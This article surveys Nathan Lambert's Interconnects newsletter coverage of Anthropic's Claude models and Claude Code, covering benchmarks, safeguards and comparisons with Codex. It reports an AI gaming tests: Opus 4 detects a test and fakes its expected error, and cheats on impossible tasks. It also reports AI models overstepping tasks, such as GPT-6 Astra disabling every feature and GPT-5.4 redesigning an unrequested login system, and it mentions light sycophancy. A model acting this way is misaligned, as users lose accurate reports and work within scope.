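# Interconnects on Anthropic's Claude models and Claude Code

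## The newsletter, its author and the Claude releases it covers

Interconnects is a newsletter about what the newest language models can do, how companies train them, and where the technology is heading. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains language models, founded and runs it. It comes out one to three times a week and includes essays, model reviews, interviews with researchers and surveys of models that anyone can download. It has regularly covered Claude, the family of language models from the American company Anthropic, since 2024, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool built around Claude, since 2025. In that time, Lambert made Claude his everyday assistant, doubted Anthropic's focus on code but later credited it, and attacked Anthropic's restrictions on the model Claude Fable 5.

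Lambert reported in *Interconnects* in mid-2026 that the newsletter had recently passed 70,000 subscribers, about 900 of whom paid. Its home page now lists over 80,000. He describes its core readers as people who build frontier AI or hope to: laboratory researchers, investors, students, and policymakers who follow the subject closely. He intends to keep that niche rather than seek a wider public, and he admits that the writing is "sometimes a bit raw, sometimes a bit too technical". He uses language models for copy editing but not for writing prose. He also records the essays as audio. Lambert (2026) announced in *Podcast #21* that he now makes a monthly podcast with Florian Brand, an evaluation specialist.

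### Lambert's work and interests

Until June 2026, Lambert led post-training for Olmo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle. He published his farewell to the institute in Interconnects on 2 June. He has since become executive director of Trillium Labs, another nonprofit, which works toward an open science of frontier AI.

Post-training comes after a model has learned from bulk text, and it shapes how the model answers and acts. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people prefer. OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern in March 2022. The model first learns to imitate answers that people have written. People then compare answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns from their choices to predict which answer a person would prefer. Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm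 adjusts the original model so that the reward model gives its answers higher scores.

Recipes have grown considerably since then. Lambert and Finbarr Timbers, a former Ai2 colleague, discussed the history of these recipes on the podcast in June 2026. Tülu 3, an Ai2 recipe from November 2024, added rewards based on results a program can verify, such as the answer to a math problem. Two months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek made large-scale reinforcement learning of this kind central to its R1 model. By 2026 several developers were training separate specialists for math, code and other fields, then merging them into one general model. In the merging step, the general model writes its own answers and learns, at each token (a word or piece of a word), to bring its probabilities closer to those of the relevant specialist. This is a kind of distillation, which means training one model on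 the outputs of another.

Lambert worked on Tülu 3 and has written a textbook on RLHF, so he draws on practical experience when he explains why Claude sounds the way it does. Interconnects' *Switched to Claude 3.5*, his mid-2024 review, attributed Claude's style to "focused and effective fine-tuning" by a team that agreed on how the model should sound. This is only an informed guess. Lambert pointed out in June 2026 that Anthropic had not documented how it made Fable 5 so much stronger, and he has told Timbers that the simple recipe behind Olmo 3 no longer represents what the frontier laboratories do. He gave the need to catch up with their methods as a reason for taking on paid advisory work that month. In the Claude 3.5 review, he also acknowledged that he stood to benefit professionally from a story in which RLHF matters more and more, and he called that story "somewhat misleading".

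He has little financial reason to flatter Anthropic or OpenAI. According to the disclosures in Interconnects, he accepts no advertising, invests only in index funds and pays hundreds of dollars a month for the AI services he uses, so he compares Claude with ChatGPT as a paying customer of both. Since June 2026 he has been a paid adviser to Arcee AI, which builds open models, and to Mercor, which he regards as an ally on transparent evaluation and open post-training.

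Lambert has a stronger interest in his own field, where he builds and campaigns for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Claude is closed, so customers can use it only through products from Anthropic and its partners. Anthropic's decisions can also affect his work directly. When it launched Fable 5, it added filters against distillation and altered how the model handled AI-research requests without telling the user, a practice it changed within two days. Two months earlier, its announcement of a model called Claude Mythos had set off a round of warnings about open-weight models, which Lambert called fearmongering. His praise of Claude doesn't help the cause of open models, so it is easier to trust than his complaints about Anthropic's restrictions, which do help that cause and need firmer support from documents.

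### Terms that the reviews take for granted

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. Some organizations combine several benchmarks into an index. Version 5 of the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. Lambert wrote in *Interconnects* in October 2026 that such a measure has to be reduced to one number or nobody can discuss it, but that every way of doing this distorts something.

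Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, a model that reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps to finish a task. Anthropic first released it as a limited preview on 24 February 2025, as a command-line tool in which the programmer types instructions into a text window. That May, Anthropic opened it to all customers with the Claude 4 models and added extensions for two popular code editors, VS Code and JetBrains. Its main rival in Lambert's reviews is OpenAI's Codex, a name that covers both an agent and the models tuned for it.

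The harness is the software around the model. It supplies tools, manages the context (the text the model can draw on at a given moment) and presents the work to the user. In his April 2026 essay on Mythos, Lambert listed three things anyone would need to build and deploy a comparable system: the trained weights, the computing power and software to run them, and the harness. The harness also complicates reviewing, because someone who likes Claude Code after a week of use cannot easily tell whether the model or the harness is responsible. Lambert has called it a "welcome simplification" that open models can be measured without that extra layer.

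### Anthropic's model names

Anthropic numbers its Claude models by generation and names them by size within each generation. It introduced this scheme with Claude 3 on 4 March 2024, with Opus as the largest model, Sonnet in the middle and Haiku as the smallest. In *The new Claude 3 model family from Anthropic*, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) listed launch prices of $15 per million input tokens for Opus, $3 for Sonnet and 25 cents for Haiku.

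The names show a model's rank only within its generation, and they have not always been unique. Anthropic released two models named Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one in June 2024 and one in October 2024. Lambert calls the second "Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New)". The identifiers Anthropic gives software developers for the two models differ only in the date at the end.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a class above Opus, at a preview price five times that of Opus. Fable is the public version. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organizations with a beneficial purpose in those fields can apply for Mythos. Fable 5 cost twice as much as the Opus model available at the time. But a higher class is not always a better choice. Anthropic's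 *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) rates that model level with Fable 5.1 on most work, and the company's *Models overview* recommends Opus 5.5 as the starting point for most customers and Fable 5.2 for demanding reasoning and very long tasks.

### Releases and verdicts

*Interconnects* does not appear to have published a full review of Claude 3. Willison thought the release was a very big deal because no other model had consistently beaten OpenAI's GPT-4 on benchmarks, even self-reported ones, in the year since GPT-4 came out. Lambert gave his opinion only later, in the review of Claude 3.5. He accepted that Claude 3 was clearly better on paper, but wrote that it "wasn't enough to unstick me" from ChatGPT.

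On 23 October 2024, Lambert wrote about the second Claude 3.5 Sonnet, explaining computer use, in which the model itself operates a computer, and comparing the three leading laboratories. Interconnects reviewed the next two releases in *Claude 3.7 thonks and what's next for inference-time scaling* (2025) and *Claude 4 and Anthropic's bet on code* (2025). Lambert gave a retrospective verdict on Claude Opus 4.5 in his 9 February 2026 essay on its successor.

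| Claude release | Date | *Interconnects* piece | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 | 4 March 2024 | Remark in *Switched to Claude 3.5* | Better on paper, but no reason to switch |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | *Switched to Claude 3.5* | Slightly more reliable than ChatGPT; Lambert's new first choice |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 22 October 2024 | *Claude's agentic future and the current state of the frontier models* | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each lead somewhere |
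| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the Claude Code preview | 24 February 2025 | *Claude 3.7 thonks and what's next for inference-time scaling* | "a solid improvement, but not a step change" |
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | *Claude 4 and Anthropic's bet on code* | Same strengths as Claude 3.5 Sonnet: personality and software engineering |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Late 2025 | Remark in *Opus 4.6, Codex 5.3, and the post-benchmark era* | A "step change in performance" inside Claude Code |
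| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | *Opus 4.6, Codex 5.3, and the post-benchmark era* | One side of a contest with Codex that benchmarks no longer settle |
| Claude Mythos (preview) | 7 April 2026 | *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* | Very strong stated abilities; the alarm about open models is misplaced |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026 | *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* | The smartest model on public sale, under unevenly applied safety rules |
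| Claude Fable 5.1 | About 1 September 2026 | Remark in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* | A ranking below GPT 6.1 Terra is a sign of strain in the index |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | Remark in the podcast of 25 October 2026 | "Really, really grindy" beside Fable |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | No review by 2 December 2026 | None |

The date given for Fable 5.1 is that of an early review by Parrott and Shipper (2026) in *Vibe Check*, a series from the media company Every. On the October podcast, Lambert referred to Fable and Opus without version numbers, when the current versions were Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. He said he still used Fable for "very blurry things", such as checking his slides, because it seemed to understand him a little better.

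The table leaves out several releases for which no *Interconnects* verdict is known. The newsletter writer Andreas Maier (2026), in *Both Columns, One Vendor*, dates two of them, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, to 16 April and 28 May 2026. Lambert published on open models, distillation and Chinese laboratories in those weeks, and no title in his audio feed refers to a review of either model. A third is Opus 5, which Anthropic launched on 24 July and presented as close to Fable 5 at half the price. So Lambert follows Claude closely but does not review every version, and since the summer of 2026 his known comments on it have been asides in pieces on other subjects.

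He has also judged the models after very different amounts of use. He reviewed Claude 3.5 after a week or so of heavy work with it, but called his Claude 3.7 piece a lunch-break post. He published his verdict on Fable 5 on launch day, remarking that after such a large jump in benchmark scores, testing was hardly needed to show that it was "an incredible tool". Three days later, on 12 June, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to comply with US export controls. It restored access on 1 July (Willison, 2026).

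Some of Lambert's judgments rest on his own daily use of Claude and Claude Code, and others on benchmark scores and the documents Anthropic issues with a release. The rest are forecasts about the company and coding agents, and enough time has passed to check many of them against what happened.

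## Judgments from daily use of Claude and Claude Code

Lambert switched his main assistant from ChatGPT to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in mid-2024. When he announced the switch in Interconnects, he put Claude only a few percentage points ahead in how reliably it did what he needed, but he gave no count behind that figure. He was comparing it with GPT-4, which he still used in ChatGPT instead of the newer GPT-4o.

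Most of his reasons were about Claude's manner. Claude used fewer words than ChatGPT and chose them more carefully. It stayed on the topic of his instructions, and when he asked for finished code, it was quicker to stop using placeholders such as "your code here". ChatGPT had needed careful formatting and reminders like "no yapping", whereas he could paste almost anything into Claude and usually get a usable answer.

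His complaints were about the product. Claude could not generate images, and running code was harder than in ChatGPT. He thought Artifacts, a panel that displays the documents and small programs Claude makes, was a first version of what was missing. He preferred the look of Claude's interface. For large files, such as whole podcast episodes, he still used Google's models.

### Where Claude's character comes from

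Lambert guessed that a like-minded team had tuned Claude's style. He also looked back to Claude 2.1, which Anthropic had trained to decline more of the questions it could not answer. Users complained about the refusals, but Lambert later saw this work on honesty as preparation for what he liked in Claude 3.5. He suspected that a model that is better at identifying which questions it can answer also follows instructions more closely. He had not tested this, and the two abilities could have improved separately.

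He was cautious about RLHF because he thought it mainly draws out performance that the underlying model already has, and that most of the gains companies get from post-training probably come from well-chosen data. So his account explains why Claude was pleasant to work with better than it explains why Claude could solve a given problem.

Lambert returned to the subject in early 2025 with Interconnects' *Character training*, which defines the practice as post-training that shapes the manner of a model's answers rather than their content. Anthropic first used it on Claude 3. Amanda Askell, who works on alignment there, had described the procedure in an interview that Lambert quotes. Researchers write down the traits they want. The model then writes user messages relevant to a trait, answers them, and ranks its answers by how well they fit the trait. Training favors the higher-ranked answers.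 People don't supply the preferences, though Anthropic's researchers check how each trait changes the model's behavior.

Lambert took this as a sign that RLHF and related methods had become tools for performance more than for safety. Anthropic's *Claude's Character*, by contrast, warns against treating character as a product feature, because a model's traits affect how it reacts to new and difficult situations, and counts good character among the core goals of alignment. The same training could serve both performance and safety. Lambert's more basic complaint was that nobody outside the laboratories could measure the effects of character training or its drawbacks. Rivals could evidently use it too, since he found that a February 2025 update to GPT-4o had made ChatGPT "very Claude 3.5-like" on basic tasks.

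Lambert then helped run an experiment that trained chosen personalities into open models, described in *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote. He explained the two stages in *Opening the black box of character training* (2025). First, a separate teacher model answered prompts using a written description of the personality, and the smaller model learned to prefer those answers to its own. The smaller model then trained on text in which it had explained itself and talked through situations in character.

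To measure the result, the team trained a classifier to identify which of 11 characters had produced a piece of text. It was right more often for models trained this way than for models that had only been prompted or whose internal activity the team had adjusted directly. Lambert's main conclusion was that it is easy to put a character into a model but hard to make the data match the intended character. This fits his 2024 guess about Claude, since agreement within a team would help with matching the data to the character.

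### Claude 4: good, slow and easy to leave

Lambert had switched to Claude in 2024, but by the time Anthropic released Claude 4 in May 2025, he had gone back to ChatGPT and Google's Gemini for much of his use. He wrote in Interconnects that his informal tests of the new models gave good results, but "not good enough to break my habits". Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 immediately seemed much slower to him than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and he kept running into usage limits on Claude's website. He also admitted that he was the wrong customer, because Anthropic had built the models for sustained software work and much of his code was one-off hacks.

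Claude Code was the exception, and he liked it best of the few agents he had tried in the previous six months. He still ranked it first in September, in *Coding as the epicenter of AI progress*, when it ran Opus 4.1, with Codex close behind. Codex was available for $20 a month, while Opus required a plan costing at least $100.

That September essay also has Lambert's best evidence that the harness matters. Claude Code and two competing products, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, could all run Claude Sonnet 4. Using that model in all three, he found Claude Code far better than Cursor, and Cursor far better than Copilot, which he called "borderline drunk at the wheel". He thought Claude Code was better because Anthropic's engineers had long practice in getting the most out of their own models, and doubted that they were simply better at building software. He gave no matched set of tasks, but the gaps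 he described were too large to be explained by small differences in his requests.

### Opus 4.5 in Claude Code

Lambert was most enthusiastic in January 2026, in *Claude Code Hits Different*. He compared using Opus 4.5 in Claude Code to trying ChatGPT for the first time. He could describe software and watch the agent build it, and he began looking for work that suited the tool.

Anthropic released Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, and he was puzzled that he noticed the jump in Claude Code only weeks after the model had arrived there. He suspected that a small change to the product had produced large gains, "real (or perceived)". One reader suggested in the comments on Interconnects that Anthropic had recently turned on extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it acts, by default. The only reply was "no idea!" The cause is unknown, but a jump that comes weeks after a release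 is hard to explain by the model alone.

This is why Lambert said the "magic" lay in the product around Claude, though he also called Claude an excellent model, maybe the best. He compared Anthropic's approach to Apple's, in which one company designs the hardware and software to work together. But he thought Anthropic had merely got there first, and he expected other companies to build something as good.

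Claude Code works through the command line, so it can operate most of a computer. Lambert stressed its uses beyond programming. People were using it to manage email and calendars, search their notes and help with decisions. He imagined it running a small AI research station on the DGX Spark, an Nvidia computer on his desk. When Claude made a mistake or went against his taste, he added a reminder to CLAUDE.md, a text file of standing instructions that Claude Code reads when it starts. The correction carries over to later sessions without changing the model's parameters. Lambert said this was beginning to feel like continual learning.

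He was more reserved about large production codebases, which he considered much harder for Claude than starting from an empty folder. He guessed that Claude could add a feature to an application as complex as Slack, but only after clearing many hurdles, including the company's standards for code quality.

His own projects were mostly easier ones. Interconnects' *Use multiple models* reports that Opus 4.5 updated the charts for one of his research projects and edited parts of his textbook over the winter holidays. *Get Good at Agents*, from 21 January, also mentions building a verification bot for his Discord server and modernizing an old research project. The hardest project was a substantial feature for a reinforcement-learning codebase, which he said was close to done. He left agents working on that code while he was at dinner or at his job, and found them slow but able to catch most of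 their own mistakes. He wrote that he urgently wanted to move the agents from "toy software" to long, meaningful projects.

Even then he did not rely on Claude alone. He planned work with GPT-5 Pro and had Claude Code carry it out. When one model got stuck, he gave the same problem to another, and this often solved it. He reasoned that each model must have a fairly high chance of solving such problems, because switching would almost always fail if the chances were low. The argument has a gap, because the second model also starts without the first one's wrong turns. Restarting the same model might have helped too, but he did not report trying that.

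### Claude against Codex

On 5 February 2026 Anthropic released Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. Lambert, who had relied mainly on Claude Code until then, used both models for a few days before writing *Opus 4.6, Codex 5.3, and the post-benchmark era* (2026) for Interconnects. He followed it in March with *GPT 5.4 is a big step for Codex*. By then OpenAI had updated its model again, while Anthropic's was still Opus 4.6.

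Several of his comparisons involve git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code. A branch is a separate line of work within a project, and a pull request, or PR, is a request for the project's owners to merge that work. When a long session fills the model's limited context, the harness compacts it by replacing earlier material with a summary.

| Point of comparison | February: Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | March: Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 |
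|---|---|---|
| Git operations | Codex much improved; versions up to 5.2 often failed to create a branch | The old failures have gone |
| Vague requests, such as "clean up this branch and push the PR" | Claude generally gets it right; Codex can skip files or misplace them | Claude is better at inferring intent; GPT-5.4 does what the user literally asks |
| Finding bugs | Small edge to Codex, partly on other people's word | GPT-5.4 ahead on the hardest coding |
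| Following instructions | Both drop some when several are waiting | GPT-5.4 very precise, but both still forget items on a list |
| Warmth | Claude Code more approachable; Codex "more Claude-like" than before | GPT-5.4 has some charm; Claude still warmer |
| Usage limits | Not compared | Lambert sometimes reaches Claude's, never comes near Codex's |
| Context handling | A bug in Claude Code can block both new messages and compaction | GPT-5.4 better; its compaction is less noticeable |

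GPT-5.4 closed the gap mainly on routine jobs. Lambert had repeatedly given up on OpenAI's earlier agents after a series of small failures, some of which he or Claude had to repair, but with GPT-5.4 he could give Codex a wide range of odd tasks. He may have given GPT-5.4 slightly too much credit, since the failed git operation he recalled in March came from GPT-5.2 Codex, and he had already praised GPT-5.3-Codex for its progress with git.

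Lambert's comparison of usage limits is weaker than it looks because he paid $200 a month for ChatGPT and $100 for Claude, and one would expect the cheaper plan to run out sooner. He also said OpenAI's models need fewer tokens to reach their best results, which would help with both limits and context. His figures don't show how much of the difference in limits comes from that efficiency and how much comes from price.

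By March he thought OpenAI had the advantage in speed, context management, usage limits and difficult coding, but he still started his day by typing "claude" into the terminal. He enjoyed Claude a bit more, for reasons he didn't expect any benchmark to capture. He preferred it for work that called for an opinion, and would give GPT-5.4 a long, very specific list of tasks.

In Interconnects' *Some ideas for what comes next* (May 2026), he judged GPT-5.5 "a bit smarter" and was arranging much of his work around the Codex app, though he kept Claude for writing and broader tasks. He was also running Codex from his phone, whereas in January he had looked forward to managing his Claude agents that way from a coffee shop.

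Lambert's October remark about "blurry" work for Fable and "grindy" work for Opus was part of an argument about price and speed. He was discussing Kimi K3.1 Pro, a very large Chinese model, and said that a model so big and slow has to be good at exploring problems whose solution is unclear. He thought Fable met that standard. For repetitive work toward a known goal, he thought open-weight models had the better case because they can be made faster and cheaper. He has a professional stake in the claim about open-weight models, but his view of Fable has some outside support. Willison reported the same month that a game developer named Jacob credited Fable 5 and 5.1 with making highly autonomous work possible and found that Opus 5.5 fell a little short. When Jacob's team asked GPT-6 Astra to fix security problems, it disabled every feature in the product.

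The programmer who blogs as Kix was less impressed. Kix had expected a model at least twice as smart as Opus, but writes in *Fable is... okay* that Fable felt like Opus with a better memory. Kix was already using Opus 4.8 to plan changes and direct other agents, usually GPT models, which wrote cleaner code. Users whose workflows already make up for a model's weaknesses may well notice less improvement when the next model fixes them.

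### How far one user's experience can be trusted

Lambert's judgments are useful mainly because he has used the models over a long period. In April 2026 he wrote that a few hours in his own workflows were a good test of a new Claude or GPT model. His experience with Opus 4.5 is a counterexample, because he noticed a jump weeks after launch that a few hours of use in launch week would have missed.

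Other programmers noticed the improvement too. Willison (2025) signaled on launch day that the model was hard to judge, titling his piece *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*. He later described models as improving step by step until they cross "an invisible capability line". *November Inflection* (2026), an essay on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, includes that description and, like Lambert, singles out Opus 4.5 with Claude Code. Its author had written code by hand for almost four decades and stopped in late 2025. These accounts make it unlikely that Lambert imagined the whole improvement, although writers who follow the same online discussion are not fully independent witnesses.

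Agreement is weaker on the finer comparisons. Lambert said in March that he had not been deep in software engineering for months and had mostly worked on data analysis, research and small projects he had built himself. A commenter on his February essay, who had a codebase of about a million lines, reached nearly the opposite verdict. The commenter found the GPT models much better at following written project instructions over long periods, and disliked Claude's habit of doing more than asked. Claude's skill at guessing intent was worth little to the commenter, who would never write a request as loose as "create a branch and push it".

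GPT-5.4 did not always follow instructions literally either. It won all of Parrott and Shipper's planning tests in March, then tried to redesign a login system it had not been asked to change. Lambert's descriptions of temperament are best read as reports of how each model behaved with his prompts, settings and kind of project.

Lambert's fondness for Claude is harder to weigh, because enjoying a tool is a good reason to choose it but can mislead someone judging how much work it gets done. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, wrote in *GPT-5.4 is a substantial upgrade* that he too took "more joy" in Opus 4.6 than in GPT-5.4. Lambert himself listed "light sycophancy", a mild tendency to flatter, among the things that made Claude Code so appealing. In his September 2025 essay, he quoted Ross Taylor, whom he had interviewed that July, describing days with Claude Code that felt amazing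 and effortless, though Taylor was "pretty sure" he had done less work.

A controlled trial found the same kind of error. In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 tasks done by 16 experienced open-source developers. With AI, mostly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, the developers took 19% longer, but they believed afterward that it had made them about 20% faster. METR's follow-up in February 2026 suggested that newer tools do speed developers up, but the estimate was unreliable because many developers would no longer do some tasks without AI.

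## Judgments from benchmarks and Anthropic's release documents

Benchmarks should correct some of the errors in personal impressions, because every model faces the same tasks. In his Interconnects review of Claude 4 in May 2025, Lambert looked closely at Anthropic's scores and found them hard to use. He wrote that the new models were only a minor step up from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, even on tests Anthropic had picked, and did worse on some popular coding benchmarks.

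Anthropic published results on seven tests, of which Lambert counted three as mostly about coding agents, three as about knowledge and one as about very hard math. Google had recently reported results on 11 tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro, only one of which resembled agent work. Lambert concluded that Anthropic was choosing tests to match the uses it was selling. He slightly overstated the focus on code, since one of his three coding tests, TAU-bench, has the model handle customer service for an airline and a retailer.

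### Scores from several attempts at once

His sharper complaint was about parallel test-time compute, which means generating several answers to one problem and selecting the best. Anthropic used it on four of the seven tests, including SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. In the standard run, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4*, Opus 4 solved 72.5% of them and Sonnet 4 solved 72.7%. Anthropic also reported higher scores, 79.4% and 80.2%, from a longer procedure:

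1. The model makes several separate attempts at the same problem.
2. Anthropic throws out every attempt that breaks the tests already visible in the project.
3. An internal scoring model chooses one of the remaining attempts, and only that one counts.

The scoring model chooses among the candidate fixes without using the hidden tests that decide the final score. This makes the method stricter than pass@10, a common measure that gives credit if any of ten attempts is right. Lambert thought customers would benefit from the method because someone with ten candidate fixes still has to find the good one, and the scoring model does that for them. He expected Anthropic to sell it soon, but customers could not use it in May 2025, so he called the presentation "arguably misleading". With the extra procedure, Opus 4 solved about 35 more of the 500 problems.

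The complaint applies more to Anthropic's chart, which showed the higher scores as shaded bars, than to its text, which gave the lower scores and explained the procedure in an appendix. Even the lower scores were little help in choosing a model. Sonnet 4 scored slightly higher than Opus 4 at a fifth of the price, yet Anthropic said Opus was better in most areas.

Lambert listed three reasonable ways to compare models. The first is to report scores only for the versions customers can use. The second is to compare every system at its best performance, however much computing that takes. The third is to publish the computing used on each prompt and compare models that used similar amounts. He thought only the first was arguably practical, because companies don't release the data for the others. In practice, he wrote, people ignore the shaded bars.

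If applied strictly, the first method would also require testing with the harness that customers use. Anthropic tested Claude 4 with just a command line and a file editor, not with Claude Code. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* found that changing only the harness shifted SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking. The choice of harness can therefore matter more than parallel attempts did for Claude 4. Anthropic's chart had another mismatch, because OpenAI's scores covered only 477 of the 500 problems.

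### The fall in reward hacking

Lambert thought a result on reward hacking in the Claude 4 system card summed up much of the release. Reward hacking is when a model gets a good score by taking a shortcut instead of doing the task. Users had complained about it in Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

In an example Anthropic published, Opus 4 was writing code to check version numbers, and one test required the code to reject a valid number. Opus 4 concluded that the test was probably wrong. It then added code that detected when this test was running and produced the required error, so that the test would pass without any improvement to the program.

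Anthropic reported that both Claude 4 models were 65% less likely than Claude 3.7 Sonnet to take such shortcuts on tasks that invite them. It also reported an average drop of 67% for Opus 4 in hard-coding, where a model writes in the expected answer instead of solving the problem. In another widely repeated result, telling Opus 4 not to cheat cut its rate of cheating on impossible tasks from 47% to 5%. Anthropic corrected its numbers for the impossible tasks in September 2025, so those two figures may be out of date.

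The tests are sensible. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025), issued with Opus 4.1, describes coding problems where a shortcut is tempting but an honest solution exists. Anthropic checked the answers with a classifier and with tests the model had not seen. It also gave Claude Code impossible requests to see whether the model would admit it couldn't do them or fake a result.

These results support Lambert's reading that Claude 4 had become more reliable in ways the main scores didn't reflect. A programmer would notice fewer faked fixes even if the SWE-bench score hardly moved. But the percentages come from tasks chosen because models tend to cheat on them, so they don't show how often customers will meet the problem in ordinary work. Opus 4, the larger model, and Opus 4.1, the next release, both cheated somewhat more than Sonnet 4, and Anthropic thought Opus 4.1 might be slightly worse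 than Opus 4 in real use.

### The "post-benchmark era"

In June 2025, a month after the review, Lambert predicted that more releases would resemble Claude 4, with small gains on benchmarks and "a big step" in practical use. He expected critics to cite flat scores as evidence that AI had stopped improving, and thought it would take more careful work to tell whether they were right.

By February 2026 he was writing in Interconnects about a "post-benchmark era". He argued that from roughly 2023 to 2025, companies were adding the basic abilities of modern models, such as using tools and reasoning at length, and higher scores came with improvements that anyone could notice in a chat window. By contrast, he barely looked at the scores for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, noticing only that Opus was a bit better at search and that Codex used far fewer tokens per answer. Neither difference was enough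 to convince him that a model was much better, so he compared them by using both. He also credited Anthropic with being the first laboratory to shift its message from standard tests to agents.

Lambert's main cautionary example was Google's Gemini 3 Pro. In November 2025 many observers thought it had put Google back in the lead, but two months later it had almost no influence among coding agents. This is good evidence that a model can be acclaimed at launch and still matter little in the area Lambert cares about most. It is less direct evidence against benchmarks, because he illustrated the acclaim with a reporter's description of the mood and did not compare Gemini's coding scores with its later performance.

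### Fable 5 and the return of large gains

Four months later, benchmark scores impressed Lambert again. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* describes a "remarkable leap" on nearly every relevant test, and his launch-day verdict rested mainly on those scores. He found the jump more convincing because he thought Anthropic had cared less about benchmarks than OpenAI or Google. The price also impressed him. Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, twice as much as Opus 4.8 but less than GPT-5.5 Pro.

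Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gives the scores, in percent:

| Benchmark | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 95 | 88.6 | Not given |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder problems, larger changes) | 80 | 69.2 | 58.6 |
| FrontierCode, Diamond subset (difficult patches, graded for quality) | 29.3 | 13.4 | 5.7 |
| OfficeQA Pro (office work) | 57.9 | 48.1 | 52.6 |
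| OSWorld-Verified (operating a computer) | 85.0 | 83.4 | 78.7 |
| AutomationBench (automating business tasks) | 17.4 | 15.5 | 12.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 84.3 | 82.7 | 83.4 |

Fable 5 improved substantially, but unevenly across benchmarks. It more than doubled the Opus score on FrontierCode, but its lead on Terminal-Bench was too small to mean much. Anthropic and the maintainers of Terminal-Bench each ran GPT-5.5 with the same harness and settings, and got 83% and 81%. The difference between those runs is larger than Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5.

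Terminal-Bench also shows how much the safeguards could lower performance. In 20.9% of trials, Fable 5's safety classifiers intervened and Opus 4.8 took over the task. Mythos 5, the same model with fewer restrictions, scored 88%. Lambert warned that, because of such handovers, the public might not get the performance reported in the published scores. His warning applies to several tests, including the very hard question set Humanity's Last Exam, for which Anthropic published only a Mythos 5 score. The scores in the Fable 5 column already include the handovers.

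An early test supported Lambert's verdict. Willison (2026), in *Initial impressions of Claude Fable 5*, tested the model for about five and a half hours on launch day. He called it slow and expensive, but had trouble finding tasks it could not do. It wrote almost all of a new version of one of his software libraries, which felt to him like several days' work. He used $110 of tokens that day at list prices, more than the price of his monthly subscription.

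None of this explains how Anthropic made the model better. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the model's size, design, training data and training methods as undisclosed. Lambert could only repeat the common view that the gains came from advances in every part of the process. The system card is therefore much better evidence of what the model could do in June 2026 than of how it came to do it. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself and generally took competitors' scores from the competitors' own reports or public leaderboards.

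His working habits are consistent. He uses both models when they are close and accepts the scores when one is far ahead on many tests. His claim in February that users could no longer learn much from launch scores is less consistent with what he did four months later, when he learned nearly all he needed from them. His June 2025 prediction fits Claude 4 but not Fable 5, which made large gains on benchmarks and in use. He quoted that prediction in the Fable essay and conceded that some of the dynamics had changed, but put off explaining why.

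Lambert was more moderate in his October 2026 essay on the Artificial Analysis index. He called such indexes "incredibly useful for the community and massively flawed", and wanted the field to phase out single scores over time. He thought the new ranking looked reasonable overall, despite the odd placing of Fable 5.1. He explained that a single score mixes tests of open-ended work, which often needs a large model, with tests of skills for repetitive tasks.

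This reasoning risks being circular: if an index is considered right when it matches experience and strained when it doesn't, it can never correct experience. Lambert did change his mind on one point because of the new version, conceding against his own interest that the old index had rated open-weight models too highly. He was less happy that Artificial Analysis had moved toward private tests. Keeping the questions secret makes it harder to train for them, but it also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes.

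### The hidden limits on AI research

In his essay on Fable 5, Lambert also criticized the model's safeguards. Most of them were visible to users. When a safety classifier detected a request about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user was notified. Anthropic acknowledged that it had tuned the classifiers cautiously and that they would catch harmless requests, but said they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Lambert found the cybersecurity and biology filters very sensitive, but thought Anthropic was within its rights to use them and had applied them consistently.

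He objected to how Anthropic limited Fable 5's help with building frontier language models, including work on large-scale training systems and AI chip design. The original system card said these limits "will not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make it less effective by altering the prompt, steering the model's internal activity or adjusting a small set of parameters. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

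Anthropic also put the limits on AI development where few customers would look. The launch announcement promised to discuss each new safeguard in turn, but covered only cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation, and a rule on keeping data for 30 days. The limits on AI development appeared only in the 319-page system card, so Lambert's description of them as "under the fold" was fair.
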